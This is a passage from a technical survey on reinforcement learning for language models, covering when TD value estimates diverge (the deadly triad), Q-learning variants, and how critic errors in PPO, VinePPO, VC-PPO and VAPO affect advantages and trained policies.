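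When PPO's clip takes effect, the average update is no longer the policy gradient, so convergence proofs that assume the policy gradient don't apply. Many implementations also scale down the whole gradient when it is too large. Konda and Tsitsiklis allow the actor's step to be scaled too, but by a factor that depends on the critic's current weights and not on the sample just drawn, so the average direction stays the same. Capping each sampled gradient can change the average direction, because it gives less weight to the batches with the most extreme advantages.

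**Short runs** may be the largest discrepancy. A language-model run often lasts hundreds or a few thousand updates. At $n_0=1{,}000$, the factor $n_0^{-1/4}$ in the high-probability bound is still 0.18, before multiplication by constants that nobody has computed for such a model. A decaying learning rate can also stop the policy before it reaches a stationary point. In the linear example with a critic that is always up to date, suppose the actor's step size falls steadily from 0.002 to zero over 1,000 updates. The step sizes add up to 1, and the policy covers about 63% of the distance to its resting point before it halts. Its reward curve flattens at the end just as it would if the gradient had vanished. If raising the learning rate again makes the reward resume its climb, the policy had not reached a stationary point.

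## When do value estimates diverge, and do language-model methods meet those conditions?

The convergence proofs for actor-critic methods assume that the critic's estimates would converge if the policy stopped changing, but they may not if the critic learns partly from its own predictions. Since the 1990s, researchers have known of very small problems on which such a critic's estimates grow without limit, even though every reward is zero. For the simplest critics, this growth requires three conditions at once, and most methods now used on language models lack at least one.

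### Temporal-difference learning

Let $v_w(s)$ be the critic's prediction in state $s$, where $w$ stands for its weights. When the policy moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives a reward $r$, a bootstrapping critic does not wait for the return, the total reward that eventually follows. It moves its prediction at once towards $r+\gamma v_w(s')$. This is temporal-difference (TD) learning, and its update is

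$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,\big[r+\gamma v_w(s')-v_w(s)\big]\,\nabla v_w(s).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. Language-model training usually sets $\gamma$ to 1, which means no discounting. The term in brackets is the TD error. Its target is less noisy than a return, because a return comes from a single continuation, while a good prediction averages over many.

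The update resembles gradient descent on the squared TD error, but it omits part of the gradient because it treats the target as a constant, even though the target also depends on the weights. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, describe each step as steepest descent on an error function that has changed by the next step. For a linear critic, whose prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features, the average update is $b-Aw$ for some vector $b$ and matrix $A$. If this were the gradient of a function, $A$ would have to be symmetric, because second derivatives don't depend on the order of differentiation. $A$ is generally not symmetric, so there may be no loss that training steadily reduces.

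### Two states and one weight

The simplest case of divergence comes from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, and van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, use it to explain the problem. A critic with a single weight predicts $w$ in the first state and $2w$ in the second. All rewards are zero, so the true values are zero and $w=0$ is exactly right. Now train only on the step from the first state to the second. The TD error is $2\gamma w-w$ and the gradient is 1, so each update multiplies $w$ by

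$$1+\alpha(2\gamma-1).$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, each update multiplies the estimate by 1.098, so 100 updates enlarge it about 11,500-fold. Each update raises the first state's prediction towards its target, but the two states share a weight, so the target rises about twice as far and the gap widens.

If the target is the observed return, which is zero, the factor becomes $1-\alpha=0.9$. After 100 updates, less than 0.003% of the original error remains.

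The growth also stops if training includes the second state. If the episode ends there, the TD error is $-2w$ and the gradient is 2, so this update changes $w$ by $-4\alpha w$, against $+0.98\alpha w$ from the first state, and the weight shrinks over the episode. If the process instead stays in the second state for a random number of steps, each extra visit adds another correction, and the total change remains negative. On-policy sampling protects a linear critic because the policy visits each state whose prediction has served as a target, and training then corrects that prediction.

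Giving each state its own weight would also stop the growth. The second prediction would never change, and the first would converge to $\gamma$ times the second, which may be wrong but is finite. The growth in this example therefore requires function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data together, a combination that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the deadly triad in their textbook.

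### Which results are about linear critics

Leemon Baird published the best-known counterexample to convergence in 1995. In its usual form, it has seven states, no rewards, and a linear critic with eight weights. Under the policy that the critic should evaluate, every state leads to the seventh, but training updates all seven equally often. The critic's weights grow without limit, even though eight are more than enough to represent the true values exactly. Yao (2023), in *Baird Counterexample is Solved*, notes that the example has become a common test for off-policy algorithms.

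Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that TD learning with a linear critic converges with probability 1 if the policy is fixed, the features are independent, the step sizes shrink suitably, and the algorithm samples states as often as the policy visits them. They also proved that for any sampling frequencies chosen without regard to the process, TD learning diverges for some process and some linear critic.

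Nonlinear critics can diverge even with on-policy sampling. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed an example with three states, no rewards and on-policy data. The critic has one parameter, and its three predictions trace an outward spiral as that parameter grows. Each TD target is closer to the true values than the current predictions are, but the point on the spiral nearest to the target is further out, so the parameter keeps growing. They called this critic "somewhat contrived" and left open whether a neural network could behave the same way. The rule that divergence needs the whole triad therefore holds for linear critics but not for all nonlinear ones. Their convergence theorem also does not cover a policy that keeps changing, as an actor's does.

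Nor does convergence make the critic accurate. TD targets can use the same kind of mixture as generalized advantage estimation, with a setting $\kappa$ between 0 (only the next prediction) and 1 (the full return). Most papers call it $\lambda$, which here already denotes the price of the KL penalty. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show that the critic's final error is at most

$$\frac{1-\kappa\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

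times the smallest error that any choice of weights could achieve. At $\gamma=0.99$ this factor is 1 for full returns, about 6 for $\kappa=0.95$ and 100 for $\kappa=0$. With no discounting it is infinite for any $\kappa$ below 1, so the bound gives no assurance at all.

Dimitri Bertsekas's *Counterexample to Temporal Differences Learning* describes an on-policy case in which the limit gets worse as $\kappa$ falls. The process counts down from state $n$ to 0, and the critic predicts $iw$ in state $i$. The same critic can be applied to a 50-token response that earns a reward of 1 at the end, where $i$ is the number of tokens left to write. The true value is 1 throughout. Trained on full returns, the critic settles at $w\approx0.030$, with a root-mean-square error of 0.49. Trained with $\kappa=0$, it settles at $w\approx0.0008$ and predicts values near zero at every token, with an error of 0.98.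 The TD error is $-w$ at every token except the last, so 49 of the 50 updates push the weight towards zero. For language models, with their long responses and single final reward, stable training that produces a useless critic is a more plausible failure than divergence.

### Deep Q-learning

Q-learning estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action and uses $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ as its target. It is off-policy because it evaluates the best action while the policy that gathers data also tries others. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) credits earlier work by Meyn with showing that a linear critic's weights stay bounded even in this off-policy setting, if the data come from a suitable exploring policy that favours actions with high current estimates. The paper adds a rate at which the weights approach the bounded region, but the estimates inside that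 region can still be poor.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested the triad on neural networks in 2018. They trained variants of the deep Q-network, a program that learns Atari games from the screen image, using 336 combinations of settings on 57 games, with three runs of each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in absolute value. They called any larger estimate soft divergence.

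Van Hasselt and colleagues saw no run diverge without bound, but soft divergence was common and affected 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning. Estimates often rose quickly past a million and then fell back below 100. The estimates in the two-state example recover in a similar way if a second weight $u$ is also trained, so that the predictions become $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$.

Less bootstrapping made divergence much rarer. Plain Q-learning soft-diverged in 94% of runs with one step of real reward before the critic's prediction, compared with 21% with ten steps. Double Q-learning, which chooses the best next action with the current network but takes its value from an older copy, soft-diverged in about 10% of runs. Sampling surprising transitions much more often than others, which takes the data further from the policy's own distribution, raised the rate for plain Q-learning from 52% to 77%. Contrary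 to the paper's hypothesis, larger networks soft-diverged more often than small ones under plain Q-learning (67% against 53%), but they played better.

Soft divergence usually went with low scores, but in some runs the agent played reasonably well with value estimates around 1,000, apparently because the estimates still ranked the actions roughly correctly. The experiment used small networks on games with frequent rewards, so its percentages are weak evidence about language models. It does show that the triad can be present without unbounded growth, and that an estimate can be badly wrong for a while and then recover.

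Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, derived a formula that gives each part of the triad its own factor. For small steps, one update changes the list $Q$ of all estimates to approximately

$$Q+\alpha\,K D\,(\mathcal{T}Q-Q).$$

$\mathcal{T}Q$ is the list of bootstrapped targets. The diagonal matrix $D$ holds the sampling frequencies, and $K$ describes how much an update at one state-action pair changes the estimate at every other pair. In the two-state example, $K$ makes an update at the first state change the second state's value twice as much as the first's, and the second state's sampling frequency in $D$ is zero.

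For a fixed $K$, Achiam and colleagues proved that the estimates converge if the steps are small enough and if, for every state-action pair, updates at all other pairs together influence its estimate at most $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$ as much as updates at the pair itself. This limit is 0.5% at $\gamma=0.99$ and zero at $\gamma=1$, which no network that generalizes could satisfy. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they consider it too strict to explain why TD learning so often works. Guided by the condition, they transformed the TD errors in each batch to cancel the interference between its members, and the resulting algorithm trained simulated robots stably without the usual safeguards.

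### Corrections, and what they do to the example

One of those safeguards is a target network, an older copy of the critic that supplies the predictions in the targets. In the two-state example, it slows the growth of $w$ but doesn't stop it. If training refreshes the copy every ten updates, $w$ grows about 140-fold over 100 updates instead of 11,500-fold. If the critic fits each frozen target completely before the refresh, $w$ grows by a factor of 1.98 with each refresh. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves more generally that a frozen target changes the path of a linear critic but not the point it would converge to, and that on off-policy data the critic may still never reach that point.

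Gradient-corrected TD learning removes the growth. It adds a second set of weights $h$ that learns to predict the TD error $\delta$ from the current features $\phi$, and uses that prediction to restore the missing part of the gradient:

$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\big[\delta\phi-\gamma\phi'(\phi^{\top}h)\big],\qquad h\leftarrow h+\beta\,(\delta-\phi^{\top}h)\,\phi,$$

where $\phi'$ stands for the features of the next state and $\beta$ is the step size of $h$. In the example $\phi=1$ and $\phi'=2$. If $h$ learns much faster than $w$, it stays close to $\delta=(2\gamma-1)w$, and the bracket becomes $-(2\gamma-1)^2w$. The factor per update falls from 1.098 to 0.904, so the estimate decays to zero.

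Yao reports that methods in this family also solve Baird's problem. Mahadevan and colleagues applied their two-timescale theorem to an off-policy method, gradient-corrected TD learning with mixed targets, and gave the first proof that it converges with probability 1. The proof covers only linear critics.

### The conditions in language-model training

Any critic built on a language model is a nonlinear function approximator, so every method with learned values meets the function approximation condition of the deadly triad. The methods differ on the other two conditions, bootstrapping and off-policy training.

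| Method | Bootstraps its value estimates? | Off-policy data for those estimates? | Do the divergence results apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, critic trained on full returns | No | Slightly | No |
| PPO, bootstrapped critic | Yes | No, if it trains on whole responses | By analogy only |
| GRPO | Has none | – | No |
| Asynchronous PPO, targets reweighted towards the current policy | Yes | Yes | All three conditions hold |
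| On-policy Q-learning | Yes | No | By analogy only |
| Offline Q-learning, bootstrapped targets | Yes | Yes | All three conditions hold |
| Trajectory residual minimization | No | Often | No |

The theorems show that when all three conditions hold, some critics diverge on some processes. This rules out a general guarantee of convergence, but it does not imply that a particular neural critic will diverge.

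A PPO critic trained on full returns solves an ordinary regression problem. As Tsitsiklis and Van Roy point out for linear critics, changing the sampling frequencies then only changes how much each state's squared error counts. Old data will make the critic predict the rewards of an older policy, but this bias cannot compound. Some implementations train the critic on returns and bootstrap only when they compute advantages, so the critic's errors affect the policy but not the critic's own targets.

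With a bootstrapped critic, the amount of bootstrapping depends on both $\kappa$ and response length. At $\kappa=0.95$, the final reward has a weight of about 0.6% in the target for a token 100 places before the end. At 1,000 places, the weight is effectively zero, and the target consists almost entirely of the critic's own predictions.

Whole responses nevertheless keep a linear critic stable. Take one response with zero reward and no discounting, and let $v_1,\dots,v_T$ be the predictions along it, with $v_{T+1}=0$ after the end. Small TD updates with $\kappa=0$ shrink the weights if the sum on the left is positive, and

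$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_t\,(v_t-v_{t+1})=\tfrac12\Big[v_1^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-v_{t+1})^2\Big],$$

which is positive unless every prediction is already zero. With nonzero rewards, the same calculation applies on average to the distance from the critic's resting point. If developers train only the critic's output layer and freeze the features beneath it, this covers their case for as long as the policy stays fixed. Usually the whole network learns, and then neither the linear theorem nor the spiral example settles what will happen. There is at least a simple check. When rewards are 0 or 1 and there is no KL penalty, any prediction below 0 or above 1 is impossible as a true value, just as estimates above 100 were on Atari.

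The calculation applies only if the last prediction is trained toward the outcome of a finished response. If a run cuts a response short and uses the critic's prediction at that point as the final target, it relies on the value of a state it never trains on, as in the two-state example. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) trained language models on multi-turn tasks, some of which were interrupted by system crashes. For the interrupted episodes, assigning a future value of zero led to faster learning and higher final success than bootstrapping from the critic. The paper attributes this to inaccurate critic estimates but does not report that they diverged.

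GRPO has no critic, so it has no value estimates that could diverge. A GRPO run can still collapse, but the deadly triad cannot be the cause.

Asynchronous systems keep sampling responses while training continues, so the data may be several updates old when the trainer receives them. This makes the policy's data off-policy but not necessarily the critic's. The calculation above holds for any complete response, whichever policy wrote it. A critic whose targets follow the sampled tokens simply learns the value of the policy that sampled them. (Stale samples can harm the policy in other ways.)

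The triad is complete only if training also uses old responses to train a bootstrapped critic to evaluate the current policy. The usual correction multiplies each TD error by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one, but states still appear in the data as often as they did under the old policy. The critic may then rely on its predictions for states that the current policy would reach often but that rarely appear in the old responses.

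### Q-learning for language models

A language model already outputs one number for every possible next token, and training can treat those numbers as action values. This makes the large action space a smaller obstacle to value-based methods than it looks, though *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) gives it as the reason those methods are rare in this field.

In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) write the value of a token as $\lambda\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a learned state value, so fitting the values also trains the policy. They sample from the current policy and use targets that mix predictions with observed rewards, because one-step targets would pass a final reward back to earlier tokens too slowly. They prove that an idealized version of their updates matches a modified PPO, which puts the method in the same position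 on divergence as PPO with a bootstrapped critic. In tests on summarization and dialogue with policies of about a billion parameters, the method raised the KL-penalized reward about as well as PPO did.

Offline Q-learning from a fixed collection of text would meet all three conditions if it bootstrapped in the usual way. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, suspect that the instability of such bootstrapping has discouraged people from using value-based methods at this scale. Their method avoids it. They add up the TD errors along a whole response, where the intermediate values cancel, and minimize

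$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+V_\theta(x)-\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\Big)^2,$$

where $V_\theta(x)$ comes from the model's outputs at the first token. If this is zero for every response, then $V_\theta(x)=\log Z(x)$ and the policy is exactly the reward-optimal one from the formula for $\pi^*$. The method follows the full gradient of a fixed loss, so the counterexamples do not apply. It works because appending a token to a text has only one possible result. Where the next state is random, as Kang explains, squaring a sampled TD error adds the variance of the next state's value to the loss and so changes the answer.

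Yuan and colleagues prove that their method converges to a near-optimal policy from off-policy data, assuming the model can represent the solution. On six mathematics benchmarks, it beat GRPO by an average of 1.3 percentage points. It also outperformed PPO in a comparable setup, with 22.5% less training time. Li (2026), in *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, made the gradients less noisy by comparing each response's residual with those of other responses to the same prompt. On Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, the resulting model solved 84% of problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 74% for a standard policy-gradient method.

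Even a stable loss does not determine the probability of a response missing from the training data. In the three-response example with $\lambda=0.5$, suppose the training set contains A and B but never C. A perfect fit makes B 2.1 times as likely as A, which is the correct ratio. But because $V_\theta$ can adjust, the loss is zero whether C's probability is 0, the optimal 0.71, or almost 1. Training could converge with no error on its data and still never produce C, the best response.

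## How accurate are the critics used on language models, and what do their errors do?

The critics trained alongside language models are usually good at predicting which prompts a model will answer correctly, but poor at judging which next step would help. Their errors can change what the policy learns when a prediction replaces part of the reward in the advantage calculation, although they leave the average update unchanged when the prediction is only subtracted as a baseline.

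### Errors in the baseline

The argument that removes a constant baseline from the average update also works token by token. For any number $b(s_t)$ that depends only on the text before token $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(s_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\big]=b(s_t)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)=0.$$

If the advantage is $R-\hat V(s_t)$, where $R$ is the final reward and $\hat V$ is the critic's prediction, the average update is correct even if the predictions come from a random number generator.

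Inaccurate critic predictions make the update noisier. If the model succeeds half the time from some point in a response, a perfect critic gives an advantage of +0.5 or −0.5, with a mean square of 0.25. A critic that predicts 0.2 gives +0.8 or −0.2, with a mean square of 0.34, so training needs about a third more samples for the same precision. The same error increases the noise by a larger proportion when the outcome is nearly certain. At a true success rate of 0.95, a prediction of 0.65 almost triples the mean square.

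The proof covers only the first update on each batch. On later updates, PPO's clip can remove a token's gradient when the advantage is positive and keep it when the advantage is negative. The baseline's contributions then no longer cancel exactly, so some of the critic's error affects the average gradient.

Enough noise in the critic can also ruin a run, even without bias. In *EVPO*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the outputs of a critic that had converged on FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes. The critic served only as a baseline. Performance fell steadily as the noise grew and collapsed completely at a standard deviation of 10, about twenty times the typical state value.

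### When predictions replace part of the reward

Generalized advantage estimation builds the advantage from TD errors, $\delta_t=r_t+\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$. It adds up the errors from token $t$ onwards and shrinks each by a further factor of the mixing setting $\kappa$:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\kappa\,\delta_{t+1}+\kappa^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

When the only reward is $R$ at the end and $n$ tokens follow token $t$, we can regroup the sum as

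$$\hat A_t=\kappa^n R+(1-\kappa)\sum_{m=1}^{n}\kappa^{m-1}\,\hat V(s_{t+m})-\hat V(s_t).$$

The last term is a baseline. The rest is a weighted average of the real reward and the critic's predictions at later tokens. At $\kappa=1$, this average is just the reward. At $\kappa=0.95$ and $n=100$, the reward has a weight of 0.6%, the same as in a bootstrapped critic's targets. The critic's predictions have the other 99.4%, more than half of it on the next 14 tokens.

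An error in those later predictions biases the gradient only if it depends on which token the policy chose. An error that is the same after every possible token cancels, as a baseline does. A critic that is wrong by a constant can still bias the gradient, because the error is present after tokens that continue the response but absent after the token that ends it.

Suppose a model has reached an answer and can either stop or spend another 100 tokens checking it, and it will be right 60% of the time either way. The true advantage of both choices is zero. A pessimistic critic predicts 0.3 for any unfinished text. At $\kappa=0.95$, stopping gets an average advantage of $0.6-0.3=+0.30$, while continuing gets +0.002, because the critic's predictions replace nearly all of the reward. The update therefore makes the model more likely to stop. An optimistic critic would make it more likely to keep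 writing. At $\kappa=1$, both choices get +0.30, so the error has no effect on average.

A critic can also be flat, predicting the same value $c$ at every token of a response. The formula then reduces to $\hat A_t=\kappa^n(R-c)$. At $\kappa=0.95$, a token 58 places before the end receives about 5% of the last token's signal, and the opening of a long solution receives almost none.

### Why explained variance misleads

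Developers commonly monitor a critic by its explained variance,

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R-\hat V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}.$$

An explained variance of 0 means that the critic does no better than a constant, and 1 means that it predicts every outcome. A critic can score almost as well as a perfect one without being able to rank steps. Suppose that a model solves half of its prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and that partway through a response, the steps taken so far have raised or lowered the chance of success by 10 percentage points. A critic that knows only the prompt has an explained variance of 0.64, while a perfect critic has 0.68. Nearly all of the predictable variation is between prompts, but choosing between steps depends on the small remainder. Explained variance also ignores constant errors, so the pessimistic critic in the stopping example would score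 as well as a perfect one.

Kazemnejad and colleagues found a critic of this kind in *VinePPO*. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on MATH, a collection of competition problems. To find the true value at each step of a solution, they had the policy finish the solution 256 times from that point and took the share of correct answers, which has a standard error of at most 0.03. Across their tasks the critic's explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9. (They measured it against true values and not single outcomes, so a perfect critic would reach 1.)

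They then sampled five possible next steps from the same starting point and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the best one. For most of training, it did so at close to the chance rate of 20%, and it improved only slightly. Many steps in a solution change nothing, but the five options differed enough for estimates from only nine sampled continuations to identify the best one with high accuracy.

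The critic's errors also grew as the solution progressed. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic had memorized the openings, which are similar across samples, and could not generalize to the more varied later steps. Some of those later steps strongly affect whether the solution succeeds. One problem gives $f(x)=2x-3$ and $g(f(x))=5-4x$ and asks for $g(4)$. In one solution, the model starts to compute $f(4)$ instead of finding the $x$ for which $f(x)=4$, and its chance of success drops by 0.6 at that step.

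In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, on mathematics and estimated true values from at least 128 continuations at each of 19 points in a response. The true values often jumped between neighbouring points while the critic's predictions barely moved, a pattern they call value flattening. As training went on, the critic became better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones, but its predictions varied less within each response. *Hista and Numca* (2026) reports a similar result on a benchmark of state values, where PPO critics' estimates shrank towards the average reward of a group of responses.

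Li and colleagues trace the flatness partly to the loss. When every token of a response has the same target $R$, the squared error splits into

$$\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-\bar v)^2,$$

where $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ is their average. The last term penalizes any variation within the response. This can't be the whole cause, because the loss averaged over many responses is still lowest when each prediction equals the true value. The penalty can only do lasting damage to a critic that has too little data or capacity to fit that minimum. Their other explanation fits such a critic: neighbouring states differ by one token, so a long response produces thousands of nearly identical updates that pull its predictions together.

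The remedy is to train the critic at only three well-separated points in each response, plus one near the end of long responses. This raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 37.6 to 45.6 for the 4B model and from 48.5 to 50.5 for an 8B model. Placing the three points at random gave 36.6 on the smaller model, slightly worse than ordinary PPO, so the gain depends on the spacing and not just on having fewer targets. These runs used $\kappa=1$, so the critic was only a baseline, and the eight-point difference came from noise and whatever effect the critic's errors had through clipping.

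A low explained variance is more informative than a high one. Pan and colleagues show that when the advantage is $R-\hat V$, a negative explained variance means that the critic makes the advantages noisier than a constant baseline would. Their method uses the critic as the baseline when explained variance is positive and the average reward otherwise. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a 3B model trained this way succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 31% for PPO. The gain on mathematics with a 7B model was smaller, from 37% to 42%. *T1* (2026) trained agents to work in a computer terminal. When the critic of its 27B model had a learning rate ten times the policy's, the explained variance was −39, and the advantages had forty times the variance that a constant baseline would have given. Doubling the critic's learning rate raised the explained variance to +0.11.

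### Replacing the critic with sampled continuations

Kazemnejad and colleagues' VinePPO drops the critic and instead estimates the value at the start of each reasoning step from nine sampled continuations. The advantage of a step is the value estimate after the step minus the estimate before it. Both estimates are unbiased, so the gradient is also unbiased.

The PPO runs used $\kappa=1$ because it did best in a search from 0.95 to 1. The critic's poor ranking of steps therefore could not bias those runs, except through the clip, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of noise. Much of that noise would remain even with a perfect critic, because the rest of the response may still go well or badly. If a step leaves the chance of success at one half, $R-\hat V(s_t)$ has a variance of 0.25 with any critic, while the difference between two averages of nine continuations has a variance of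 about 0.06.

VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO on both models and both datasets. With the 7B model on MATH, it matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer gradient steps and 1.5 times less time, even though each iteration took up to twice as long. With the 1.1B model, it needed a ninth of the steps and a third of the time. It also scored higher at any given KL divergence from the reference model. With the sampling temperature raised to 1.0, which makes responses more varied, VinePPO learned faster and PPO diverged. PPO's critic in that run learned from full returns, so bootstrapping cannot explain the divergence.

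Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, that feeding a text prefix back into a model does not exactly restore the state it was in when it first wrote the text, which can add noise to estimates of a token's credit. This could affect the sampled values, but it is unlikely to explain a critic that ranks at chance, given 256 continuations and steps that move the success rate by tens of percentage points.

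### How a bad starting critic shortens responses

The clearest case of a critic changing a model's behaviour comes from training a model to reason at length. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32B Qwen model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. An automatic checker gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of length. With ordinary PPO, responses became much shorter as soon as training started, and accuracy fell too.

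Yuan and colleagues blame the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. As a critic, it underestimates value more early in a response than later, so its predictions rise from token to token and early tokens receive inflated advantages. They conclude that this makes the model favour early tokens and write less.

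Inflation alone would not cause this, because an offset shared by every token that could appear at a given position cancels. In the stopping example, the error differs between tokens. At $\kappa=0.95$, continuing is scored using the critic's low predictions, while stopping is scored using the real reward, so a pessimistic critic favours stopping.

Their fix, VC-PPO, trains the critic on responses from the frozen starting policy before the policy begins to learn, and uses a different $\kappa$ for each network. The critic learns from full returns ($\kappa=1$), while the policy's advantages still use a $\kappa$ of about 0.95. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) added a $\kappa$ that depends on response length, along with four changes unrelated to the critic. The table gives percent accuracy on AIME 2024. VC-PPO's runs were limited to 8,000 tokens, and each "without" row removes one component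 from the full method.

| | VC-PPO | VAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Without critic pretraining | – | 11 |
| Without separate κ for critic and policy | 29.4 | 33 |
| Without length-dependent κ | – | 45 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Method without a critic, for comparison | 35.8 (GRPO) | 50 (DAPO, a GRPO variant) |

With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO 38.9. So a critic can be worth having on long responses, provided it starts out roughly calibrated. Removing any one of VAPO's other four changes lowered its score by 5 to 14 points, compared with 49 points without pretraining the critic.

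In the run behind the figure of 11, the critic learned from full returns throughout, so its pessimism should have faded as it saw more data, but the policy did not recover. According to *VAPO*, it collapsed in the same way as ordinary PPO, with the model answering directly without reasoning. This is probably because once the policy rarely produces long responses, training has little evidence that they do better. A temporary error in the critic then has a permanent effect on the policy. The terse style is fully an optimizer artifact, because the checker did not reward short answers and the same reward with a better starting critic produced a model that reasons at length.

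It is also easy to notice because accuracy collapses along with length. A milder bias of the same kind could leave accuracy nearly intact and change only how long the model reasons.

VAPO's length-dependent setting is $\kappa=1-1/(0.05\,l)$ for a response of $l$ tokens, or 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. With this setting, for most of the response, each token's advantage depends mainly on the critic's predictions over roughly the next twentieth of the response. The real reward has a weight of about $e^{-2}$, or 14%, with a tenth of the response still to come, and less than 0.01% with half to come. VAPO's policy therefore learned most of its reasoning from the critic's predictions, and would have learned almost nothing about that part of the response if the critic had predicted the same value throughout. VAPO's score of 60 suggests that a pretrained 32B critic tracks some real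 changes in value within a response.

### Critics that reason before they predict

An ordinary critic has to produce its estimate in a single pass through the network. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that this limits it in principle. Some decision problems have value functions that take many sequential steps to compute, and under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth can't represent those functions, however wide it is. The argument doesn't establish whether a model's chance of finishing an algebra problem is such a function, which they investigate by experiment.

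Shan and colleagues froze an 8B policy and trained critics of 0.6B to 14B parameters to predict its success, repeating each size ten times. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the small ones, and results varied widely between repeats. They then trained generative critics, which write an assessment of the partial solution before giving a score from 0 to 10. The prompt includes the policy's size and how often it has been succeeding, because a stronger model is more likely to succeed from the same partial solution. These critics were more accurate at every size and improved with scale.

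The generative critic was also better at ranking steps. It identified the best of eight next segments 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary critic and 12.5% for chance. The reference values came from only 32 continuations each, so even a perfect critic would have missed some of the segments labeled best. The improvement is real, but it leaves most of the ranking problem unsolved.

The effect on the trained policy was small. After 200 steps, the policy trained with a generative critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks in its only run. VC-PPO averaged 50.9% over three runs, the best of which reached 51.2%, and GRPO averaged 50.0%. Each iteration with the generative critic took about 2.1 times as much computation as a PPO iteration.

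All of these runs used $\kappa=1$, which probably explains why a much better critic helped so little. The critic's improved ranking of steps could not change the average update and could only reduce the noise. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what a generative critic would add in a method like VAPO, where the policy depends on the critic's predictions.

*Le Critique* (2026) gives the critic information that the policy does not see. The baseline proof still holds as long as this information does not depend on the token being judged. Explained variance rose in every environment, and the final reward rose most where the critic had improved most.

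### Slower learning or a different destination?

With full returns, critic errors don't move the stationary points of the average update, apart from the effect of the clip. A better critic should then bring the policy to the same place sooner. The experiments fit this account but can't confirm it, because they compare policies after a fixed amount of training, at most 1,000 steps for VinePPO and 200 for the generative critic. That comparison can't distinguish a slow run from a stalled one. A better test would be to continue a finished PPO run with sampled values in place of the critic's. If its accuracy soon caught up with VinePPO's, that would mean the critic had only been slowing it down.

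The two policies would probably differ even then, because noise affects which of the policies tied for best a run without a KL penalty reaches. A noisy run can also lower the probability of a rare but good response before sampling it often enough to estimate its value.

With $\kappa$ below 1, critic errors move the stationary points, as with any biased critic. Yuan and colleagues argue that any value function can go into the policy's advantage without adding bias, but their derivation holds only for the subtracted term, and the critic's later predictions remain in the average. Accepting the bias can still improve results. When they varied the policy's $\kappa$, AIME accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The unbiased setting came last, presumably because noise over thousands of tokens hurt accuracy more than the critic's errors did in a training run of that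 length. Kazemnejad and colleagues found the opposite with responses of at most 1,024 tokens, where full returns are less noisy.

Training with $\kappa$ of 0.99 can therefore produce higher scores than training on the correct gradient while still moving the policy toward behavior that the reward alone would not produce. We can't determine from benchmark accuracy after a short run how large that difference in behavior would eventually be.

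Some methods for agents rely completely on the critic. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which studies models that decide when to use a search tool, defines the advantage of a segment as the critic's prediction after it minus the prediction before it. The method overtook a PPO baseline at about the time the critic's explained variance on held-out data passed 0.60, near step 100 for a 7B model and step 150 for a 3B one. Two models are too few to establish a threshold, and here too explained variance can miss errors in the predicted differences between steps. The critic's errors are also harder to check for agents. As Zhang notes, restoring the text of a conversation does not restore the website or files that an agent has changed, so continuations sampled from the text alone may not measure the true value.

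## What objective does a method without a critic maximize?

GRPO's average update can differ from the gradient of expected reward, even though it has no critic whose errors could bias the update. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, averages over the tokens of each response, and estimates the KL penalty from samples. Each of these steps changes what training maximizes.

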